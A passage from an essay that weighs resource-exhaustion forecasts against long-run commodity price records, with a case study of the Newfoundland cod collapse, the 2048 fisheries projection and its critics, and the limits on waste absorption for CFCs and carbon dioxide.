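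Simon refused the 15 bets that Ehrlich and Schneider proposed. He said it was as if he had predicted better performances at the next Olympics and they wanted to bet on the state of the track. He would have lost 11 of the bets. In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) found that the ten-year results favoured Ehrlich and Schneider, but that the same indicators gave mixed results over a longer period. They also found that the measures of human welfare Simon preferred mostly improved.

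His objection was sound for cropland and ocean fish. The wild catch per person fell, but fish farms gave people more fish to eat. The objection was much weaker for AIDS, because deaths are a very direct measure of welfare. AIDS deaths rose steeply until about 2004, the year the bet would have ended, and have since fallen by more than two thirds.

### Prices over more than a century

Long price records are less affected by luck than a ten-year bet. In *From Boom to Bust*, Jacks (2017) collected prices for 40 commodities from 1850 to 2015 and weighted each by the value of its production in 1975. His update, *From boom to bust* (2024), extends the data to 2023 and covers 42 commodities.

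| Starting year | Rise in real prices by 2023 | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 41% | 0.28% |
| 1950 | 47% | 0.53% |
| 1975 | 16% | 0.31% |

These are small increases. If the profit on a resource had grown by 3 percent a year after inflation since 1900, as Hotelling's rule would require at that interest rate, it would now be 38 times as high. Even if profit had made up only a tenth of the price in 1900, it would now be nearly four times the full 1900 price. The five metals in the bet cost roughly what they did in 1900, although miners now produce 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel, according to Ritchie.

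The average combines two groups whose prices moved differently, which Jacks calls "commodities to be grown" and "commodities in the ground". Since 1900, oil, natural gas and precious metals have become more expensive, while grains and crops such as coffee, cotton and sugar have become cheaper. Most metals have no common trend. Aluminium, lead and iron ore fell, chromium and manganese rose, and copper has trended upwards since 1950. Malthus and Crookes both worried most about food, the group whose prices fell most consistently.

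The choice of commodities therefore largely determines the result. An earlier study by Paul Cashin and John McDermott found that real prices had fallen by about 1 percent a year since the mid-nineteenth century, which would cut them by three quarters in 140 years. But it covered only 18 commodities and left out energy. Oil made up 24 percent of the value of Jacks's sample in 1975 and 36 percent in 2011, so an index with 2011 weights gives more importance to the commodities whose prices had risen most.

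The end date also matters. Sullivan and Sznopek (2000), in *20th century U.S. mineral prices decline in constant dollars*, found that mineral prices had fallen over the century, but they wrote when prices were low. Jacks finds price swings that last for decades, usually because a large part of the world is industrialising faster than new mines can open. The latest swing began in 1996, as China's demand grew, and peaked in 2010. Using prices up to 2024, Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, found that of the four metals from the bet that Jacks covers, only copper and chromium were more expensive than in 1980. The index of all 42 commodities was also lower than in 1980. This is consistent with the rise since 1975 because prices were unusually high in 1980.

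FRED's *Global Price Index of All Commodities* rose from 100 in 2016 to 179 in January 2026, or by about a third after inflation, but 2016 was another low point. Brian Potter examined more than a hundred commodities and found that almost all farm products became cheaper until about 2000 and that most have become more expensive since. In the extracts in (Roughly) Daily's *A commodity appears at first sight an extremely obvious, trivial thing*, he suggests that prices fall most when production resembles manufacturing. His extreme example is industrial diamonds, which became 99.9 percent cheaper between 1900 and 2021 because manufacturers learned to make them.

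Twenty-five years of rising farm prices could be the start of a new trend or part of another long swing, and there is not yet enough data to tell which.

### How often exhaustion forecasts fail

Nobody has compiled a complete list of exhaustion forecasts, so nobody knows what share of them failed. The famous ones are a poor sample because alarming forecasts attract more attention. Simon found that his optimistic statistics never got as much attention as Ehrlich's warnings, and forecasts of worldwide famine sell more books than forecasts of slightly higher bread prices. Well-known forecasters may also be less accurate. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored about 28,000 predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that the better-known experts tended to be less accurate.

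Correct forecasts are also easier to forget. If a mining company expects its ore to last twelve years and closes the mine twelve years later, it has correctly forecast exhaustion, but hardly anyone outside the town will remember. Suppose 200 of 1,000 forecasts failed. If people remember half of the failures but only 5 percent of the successes, they will remember 100 failures and 40 successes, and will think that about 71 percent of forecasts fail.

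Scoring forecasts fairly requires a list drawn up before the results were known. The table of mineral lifetimes in *The Limits to Growth*, which covers 19 resources, is one such list, if it counts as a forecast. If we count from 1970 and assume continued growth in use, the dates for 15 of the resources have passed, and none of the 15 has run out. But all the dates came from the same method, which made every one of them too early by treating reserves as the whole stock, so the 15 failures are not much more informative than a single failure.

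In 2004 Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld analysed 69 estimates of the earth's carrying capacity and arrived at a best estimate of 7.7 billion people, with bounds of 0.65 and 98 billion. World population passed 7.7 billion in about 2019, but this doesn't refute the estimate, because a population can exceed its carrying capacity for a while. Most of the 69 estimates have no date, so they can't be scored.

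Population projections are the best-tested forecasts. The United Nations has published them regularly since the 1950s, so the failures and successes are equally easy to find. In 2000 a panel of the US National Research Council compared them with later counts. The average error for single countries was about 5 percent after five years and 17 percent after thirty, and the errors for the whole world were much smaller. Forecasters who relied on these projections therefore had a fairly good estimate of future population, and were wrong mainly about how much food and material those people could obtain.

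Even with a full list of forecasts, the failure rate would depend on what counts as failure, since a forecast like Brown's for fish can be scored as right or wrong.

The claim that exhaustion forecasts fail so often is therefore well supported only for public forecasts that something people buy and sell would run short worldwide by a date that has now passed. The price records support it independently, because Jacks chose his commodities by the value of their production and the length of their records, without regard to what anyone had predicted. His method could miss a material such as whale oil, which became scarce and then went out of use, though he thinks such omissions matter little. For resources that people take without paying, such as groundwater in Punjab, there is neither a list of forecasts nor a price record from which to calculate a failure rate.

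## Where the ceiling did bind

Fish in the open sea are another resource that people take without paying for it, and some forecasts about them were too optimistic. In his *Inaugural Address* (1883) to a conference at the Fisheries Exhibition in London, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley said that people could exhaust the fish in a salmon river and perhaps the oysters in an oyster bed, but that "probably all the great sea fisheries" were inexhaustible.

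Huxley thought fishermen caught too few fish to matter and that other animals killed far more. He calculated that one square mile of the cod shoals off Norway's Lofoten Islands held at least 120 million fish, while all of Norway's fishermen took no more than 80 million cod. If each cod in that square mile ate one herring a day, they would eat 840 million herring in a week, at least twice the Norwegian herring catch. He concluded that cod and herring fishermen took less than 5 percent of the fish, and that laws to restrain them were useless.

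This was a reasonable conclusion for a catch of 5 percent. Huxley also limited his claim to "our present modes of fishing", and said that fishermen had hardly begun to use steam. Like many forecasters of exhaustion, he treated the methods of his day as fixed. A century later, fleets off Newfoundland were taking about a third of the cod every year.

### How a steady catch can empty a stock

The simplest model of a fished stock comes from Milner Schaefer, the American biologist who put the ocean's yield at 200 million tonnes in 1965. In 1954 he took Verhulst's logistic equation and subtracted the catch:

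d*B*/d*t* = *rB*(1 − *B*/*K*) − *C*.

*B* is the total weight of the fish, *K* is the weight the sea would hold without fishing, *r* is the growth rate of a very small stock, and *C* is the yearly catch. A stock at *K* doesn't grow, and a very small stock adds little weight because it has so few fish. Growth is greatest when *B* is half of *K*, where it equals *r* × *K*/2 × 1/2, or *rK*/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that fishermen can take every year without shrinking the stock further.

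Suppose *r* is 0.4 and *K* is 1,000, in thousands of tonnes. The maximum sustainable yield is then 100 a year. The table compares fixed annual catches of 100 and 110, starting from a full stock.

| Year | Stock if boats catch 100 | Stock if boats catch 110 | Share of the stock that a catch of 110 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 10 | 667 | 616 | 18% |
| 20 | 600 | 500 | 22% |
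| 30 | 571 | 384 | 29% |
| 35 | 563 | 279 | 39% |
| 38 | 558 | 157 | 70% |
| 40 | 556 | 0 | |

Landings give no warning, because they stay at 110 a year for 40 years and then drop to zero. The early fall in the stock gives no warning either, because any fishery that aims for the maximum yield has to reduce the stock to about half its unfished size. After ten years the two stocks differ by only 8 percent. Even a good modern survey would miss that difference, since Canada's latest estimate for Newfoundland cod has a margin of error of more than 20 percent in each direction. By year 30, cutting the catch to 100 would no longer save the smaller stock, which now grows by only 95 a year.

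A safer rule is to catch a fixed share of the fish, so that the catch falls when the stock does. In this example the best share is 20 percent a year, which keeps the stock at 500. But whoever sets the quota must know how many fish there are. If the estimate is twice the true figure, boats take 40 percent and the stock dwindles towards zero. This happens for any values of *r* and *K*, because the best share is always half of *r*, and no stock in the model can grow faster than *r*.

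### Newfoundland cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. According to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), catches averaged about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950. European trawlers then raised the annual catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but by 1978 it had fallen to less than 140,000.

In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast and excluded most foreign boats. It adopted the safer rule, aiming to catch 16 to 20 percent of the fish each year. The stock grew, and in 1982 a government task force projected a quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. Companies borrowed heavily to build trawlers and processing plants, but the quota never passed 266,000 tonnes.

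These are Emery's figures, in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Inshore catch | Offshore catch | Total | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 113 | 117 | 230 | 230 |
| 1984 | 98 | 135 | 232 | 266 |
| 1986 | 72 | 179 | 251 | 266 |
| 1988 | 101 | 168 | 269 | 266 |
| 1990 | 113 | 106 | 219 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 90 | 150 | 190 |

The total catch stayed as steady as in Schaefer's model until shortly before the fishery closed. Inshore fishermen, who mostly set traps and nets near the coast and wait for cod to arrive, caught much less in the mid-1980s and correctly said that the stock was in trouble. But in 1990, two years before the closure, their catch was back at its 1982 level, which would have reassured an official who relied on it.

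Government scientists estimated the stock partly from research surveys and partly from how much fish commercial trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. The second method assumes that if a trawler catches half as much per hour, there are about half as many fish. But trawler captains don't fish at random. In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, Jeffrey Hutchings compared survey catches from 1981 to 1992. The share of tows that caught very little rose from 76 to 97 percent, and the share with a medium catch fell from 22 to 2 percent. Yet about 1.5 percent of tows still hit a dense patch of cod, right up to 1992. A captain with good electronics could go straight to these patches and catch as much as ever while cod grew scarce elsewhere.

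Walters and Maguire (1996) warn in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* that commercial catch rates can make scientists overestimate a stock. Peter Shelton thought this explanation for the collapse had been oversold. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, he re-estimated the stock's size from research surveys alone and found that the commercial data had inflated the estimates in some years. But he found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rates and stock size had been a significant factor in the collapse.

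By late 1988, two more years of data and better methods had revealed the size of the error. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) reported that since 1977 fishing had killed cod at least twice as fast as the government intended, and was now taking about a third of the exploitable fish each year. According to the review, scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and had been too committed to the belief that their strategy was working. Canada had deliberately set its target below the rate that gives the largest catch, so fishing at twice the target would not necessarily destroy the stock, but it left the stock with little protection against a run of bad years.

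In January 1989 the scientists advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 to save jobs and hold the stock at about its current size. The catch exceeded the quota, reaching 253,000 tonnes, because European trawlers were fishing just outside the 200-mile limit. Even then, hardly anyone expected a collapse. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, a description of the stock from shortly before the closure, reports that experts expected the stock to grow if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes.

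The weight of spawning cod fell from some 400,000 tonnes in 1988 to about 100,000 or less by 1992. The government closed the fishery on 2 July that year. It had supported about 31,000 jobs, directly and indirectly, and some 19,000 fishermen and plant workers needed emergency payments. Other Atlantic fisheries closed soon afterwards, and the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador reports that almost 28,000 people in the province came to depend on the federal support programme. According to the House of Commons' *FISH Committee Report*, people widely expected cod fishing to resume by 1994. The moratorium lasted 32 years, with limited inshore fishing in most of them.

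Researchers still disagree about how far fishing caused the collapse. Hutchings blamed overfishing alone, while others point to unusually cold water. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that between 1992 and 1994 natural causes killed cod fast enough to remove nine out of ten adults in a year. Some of those deaths may have been unreported catches. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. But every stock goes through bad years, and one that loses a third of its fish to boats each year has few older fish left to breed afterward.

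The slow recovery also supports the view that more than fishing was involved. In the example with *r* = 0.4, a stock cut to 5 percent of its maximum grows back to half within eight years if fishing stops. Fishing has killed less than 5 percent of adult northern cod a year since 2004, about the share Huxley considered harmless, yet the stock hardly grew between 2016 and 2024. Capelin remain far below their old numbers.

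Fisheries and Oceans Canada now puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 in 2024, and estimates a 70 percent chance that it is in the "Healthy Zone". Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the label reflects lower benchmarks more than extra fish, and that the same amount of cod counted as critically depleted a few years ago. The department admits that it has lowered its benchmarks and that the stock's status has improved more than its size. Still, a 60 percent rise in two years would be substantial if it is real, although the stock would remain well below the early 1960s level of about 1.6 million tonnes.

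The commercial quota rose from 18,000 tonnes when the fishery reopened in 2024 to 38,000 a year later, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Northern cod quota controversy*. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, opposed the increase to 59,000 tonnes for 2026–27. The department projects a 44 percent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than now if about 64,000 tonnes are removed each year, compared with 21 percent if nobody fishes.

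Haddock on the Grand Bank, southeast of Newfoundland, collapsed earlier. *Learning from History* (1996), a report by the FRCC, a Canadian fisheries council, blames heavy fishing in the 1950s and early 1960s. In the early 1980s the few remaining haddock produced two unusually large generations of young. Boats caught these young fish as soon as they were big enough to sell, before they could rebuild the stock.

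### The 2048 projection

In November 2006 the marine ecologist Boris Worm and colleagues published a paper in *Science*, "Impacts of Biodiversity Loss on Ocean Ecosystem Services", which projected that every species people now fish would collapse by 2048. They called a species collapsed in a given region and year if the catch was below a tenth of the highest catch on record there. By this measure 29 percent of fished species had collapsed by 2003. They fitted a curve to the yearly percentages, roughly

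share collapsed (%) = 0.0168 × *t*^1.9,

where *t* is the number of years since 1950. The curve gives about 32 percent for 2003 and reaches 100 percent in the late 2040s. Like the doomsday equation, it has no respect for what is possible, and by 2053 it has 112 percent of species collapsed.

The projection was a small part of the paper, as Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fisheries in 2048* points out, but the press release stressed it and newspapers around the world repeated it. Fisheries scientists objected mainly to using catches to measure how many fish there are. A catch can fall because a government has restricted it or buyers have lost interest. Steven Murawski and two colleagues at the US fisheries service gave the example of haddock on Georges Bank, off New England, which counted as collapsed although strict limits had allowed the stock to recover strongly. Trevor Branch argued that the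 catch data exaggerated the decline and that many fisheries were already managed effectively.

Another objection was statistical. A catch that fluctuates without any trend will set new records over time, so a growing share of later years will fall below a tenth of the record. Michael Wilberg and Thomas Miller simulated stable fish stocks and showed that this definition could produce a rising number of "collapses" among them.

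The definition can also miss a real collapse. In 1991, boats caught 150,000 tonnes of northern cod, 19 percent of the 1968 record, so the stock did not count as collapsed under the 2006 definition. A year later, it had almost no spawners left.

Worm then worked with Ray Hilborn, one of the strongest critics, and 19 other researchers, including Branch, on *Rebuilding Global Fisheries* (2009). The paper used estimates of the weight of fish in the sea rather than catches, and defined a stock as collapsed if it was below a tenth of its unfished weight. In 2007, 14 percent of the stocks that scientists had assessed were collapsed, while the 2006 curve gives 36 percent for that year. In five of ten well-studied ecosystems, boats had recently begun to take a smaller share of the fish.

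Worm and colleagues found that 63 percent of assessed fish stocks were smaller than the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and that in more than half of these, boats were still taking too much for the stock to rebuild. The share of collapsed stocks was still rising. Most of the assessments came from rich countries that manage their fisheries closely, so stocks worldwide were probably in worse condition.

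In FAO's 2026 report, 62.4 percent of assessed fish stocks were within sustainable limits, compared with about 90 percent in 1974. Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026) calls this a new low. Wyke notes in *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (2026) that the drop from 64.5 percent two years earlier partly reflects new methods and additional stocks. FAO now assesses 2,665 stocks, up from about 500 in earlier reports.

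It is bad that 37.6 percent of stocks are overfished, but the 2006 curve implied that 58 percent would have collapsed by 2023. An overfished stock can still produce a lot of fish. In Schaefer's model, a stock at 30 percent of *K* can yield 84 percent of the maximum every year. This is one reason the world's catch has stayed level while the number of overfished stocks has grown. The biggest stocks also tend to be the best managed, and 72.6 percent of the landings that FAO assessed came from sustainably fished stocks.

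### Prevented collapse or false alarm

If people heed a warning about overfishing and prevent a collapse, the warning later looks just like a false alarm, because fish are plentiful in both cases. Defenders of a failed forecast can always claim that it prompted people to prevent the harm, so that claim needs its own evidence.

The easiest way to check whether action prevented a collapse is to compare the dates. Norway imposed strict limits on Barents Sea cod in 1990, and the stock then recovered quickly. That order fits a prevented collapse, though FRCC adds that the fish were also growing and maturing unusually fast, so the limits were not the only cause. The dates don't support the same explanation for the 2048 projection, which was simply wrong. Fishing pressure had been falling since the 1990s in the ecosystems that improved, so a paper from 2006 cannot have been the cause. The US Congress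 passed a law requiring yearly catch limits a month after the paper appeared, but legislators had been working on it long before.

Earlier, narrower warnings have a better claim to credit for the recovery of American fish stocks. In 1996, after several New England stocks had crashed, Congress required managers to rebuild overfished stocks, usually within ten years. About 50 American stocks have recovered since 2000.

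To judge whether the limits were responsible, we need to know what happened to similar stocks without them. In 2020 Hilborn and colleagues found that in regions with weak management, boats took about three times as large a share of the fish, and stocks were half as abundant. Atieno reports a similar contrast from a 2025 FAO review, in which more than 85 percent of stocks were sustainable off the Pacific coast of the United States and Canada, but over half were overfished off northwest Africa. Nobody assigned the limits at random. Countries that manage fisheries well are mostly rich, and some of them import fish from countries that don't. But the gap is large, and the stocks with limits include many that had been shrinking before the limits were set.

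Cod in the Gulf of Maine, however, have stayed scarce despite very tight catch limits, probably in part because the water has warmed. Researchers who counted only the rebuilt stocks would make the same mistake as people who remember only the failed forecasts.

Forecasters could make the question much easier to answer by saying in advance what they expect with and without action. Fisheries and Oceans Canada does this for northern cod by giving separate odds for five catch levels, from zero to 86,000 tonnes a year. Once the catch through 2029 is known, readers will be able to look up what the department predicted for roughly that amount. Ehrlich predicted famine in spite of any emergency programme, so readers can't do the same with his forecast.

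### Why a higher price did not save the cod

Prices help prevent shortages of copper because someone owns the ore. A mine owner who leaves a tonne in the ground can sell it next year. Suppose a fisherman spares a tonne of young cod, which grows to 1.3 tonnes by the next season. If a thousand similar boats work the same ground, he will catch only about 1.3 kg of it, so neither he nor anyone else has a reason to wait. Economists call this open access, meaning that anyone may use a resource and nobody pays for depleting it.

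A higher price brings more copper to market, but it makes a shortage of cod worse because thinner shoals become worth fishing, which leaves fewer fish to breed. The price at the dock covers the crew and the diesel but nothing for the fish themselves, so it can stay low until the stock is nearly gone.

Open access explains the trawlers of 1968 better than it explains 1992. By then Canada decided who could fish in most of the cod's range and set a quota every year. The quota was too high because the stock estimates were wrong, and stayed too high because thousands of jobs depended on it. Someone has to limit the catch, but a limit based on bad figures doesn't help much. Huxley had seen part of this in 1883, when he thought close seasons for oysters were pointless unless someone also restricted the number taken, and that the only way to preserve the beds was to give people property in them.

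Shoppers easily replaced cod with Alaska pollock, farmed fish or chicken. Newfoundland's fishermen switched to snow crab and shrimp, which multiplied once the cod had gone, and within a few years the province's catch was worth more than before. But crab needed far fewer workers, and many fishing towns lost a large part of their population. No new technology could supply a spawning stock, so people had to leave the remaining cod alone and wait for them to breed, which took decades.

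The cod therefore differed from the metals in Simon's bet in almost every important way. Nobody could own the fish in the sea, the available figures overstated the stock, and catching slightly too many each year could lead to a collapse that was hard to reverse. Groundwater in Punjab is similar, since farmers pump it for free. Where these conditions hold, a forecaster has much less reason to expect the market to prevent the predicted depletion.

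### Limits on absorbing waste

The same conditions often apply to pollution. Air, rivers and seas can dilute or break down a limited amount of waste, and anyone can usually use that capacity for free.

Chlorofluorocarbons, once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans, are the best example of people respecting a waste limit in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and manufacturers found replacements. Atmospheric levels of the two main gases peaked in about 1994 and 2003 and have fallen since, and the ozone layer has slowly begun to recover. These changes came in the order that chemists had predicted, which is good evidence that the cuts prevented harm.

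Carbon dioxide is a much bigger problem. Burning fuel and clearing land release about 42 billion tonnes a year. Plants and oceans take up roughly half, and the rest stays in the air. The concentration there has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 425.

The warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total, at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Any temperature limit therefore leaves a fixed amount that can still be emitted, and the formula forecasters used for copper, *R*/*C*, gives how long that amount would last. The Global Carbon Project estimated that, from the start of 2026, the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C of warming, or 1,055 billion for 2°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, these amounts would last 4 and 25 years.

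The mineral table of 1972 proved wrong, so some doubt about similar estimates of how long the carbon budget will last is reasonable. Scientists could be wrong about the size of the budget by hundreds of billions of tonnes. But copper reserves grew because companies could profit from finding more, and there is no more atmosphere to find. Machines can remove carbon dioxide from the air, which would enlarge the budget, but so far they remove tiny amounts at hundreds of dollars a tonne.

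The carbon ceiling also differs from *K* in a fish stock because governments chose it, and nothing runs out at 2°C. The damage grows gradually with the temperature, except where warming crosses a threshold, such as the point beyond which an ice sheet keeps melting whatever people do. Researchers know only roughly where such thresholds lie. "25 years left" therefore poorly describes when harm begins, and people who treat it as the date of a catastrophe will probably be wrong, as were those who expected one in 1975 or 2000.

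Forecasts of global temperature have done well. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. After they adjusted for the difference between assumed and actual emissions, 14 were consistent with what happened. The projections are based on the physics of how gases trap heat, which does not change when prices or tastes do. Emissions are much harder to predict, for the same reasons that fuel use was.

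Warming limits fossil fuel use more tightly than scarcity does, so fears of running out mostly concerned the wrong limit. Burning the coal, oil and gas in known reserves would release roughly 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly three times the budget for keeping warming to 2°C. Each discovery that proved a forecast of exhaustion wrong, including the shale oil that raised American output above its 1970 peak, has added to the amount that people would have to leave in the ground to stay within that budget.

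Carbon dioxide has most of the features that made the cod collapse possible. Carbon taxes and permits cover just over a quarter of the world's emissions, so most emitters pay nothing, and each suffers only a tiny part of the damage. The harm also arrives slowly. But the amount in the air is easy to measure, and scientists have tracked it precisely since 1958, so false data are unlikely to reassure people as they did in Newfoundland.

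Nothing can replace a stable climate, though sea walls and air conditioning can reduce the harm. Fossil fuels do have good substitutes. Solar and wind power have already displaced much coal where they are cheaper. Where substitutes cost more, as in steelmaking and aviation, a company that switches pays the whole cost and receives almost none of the climate benefit, so it has little reason to switch without a tax or a law. World emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025.
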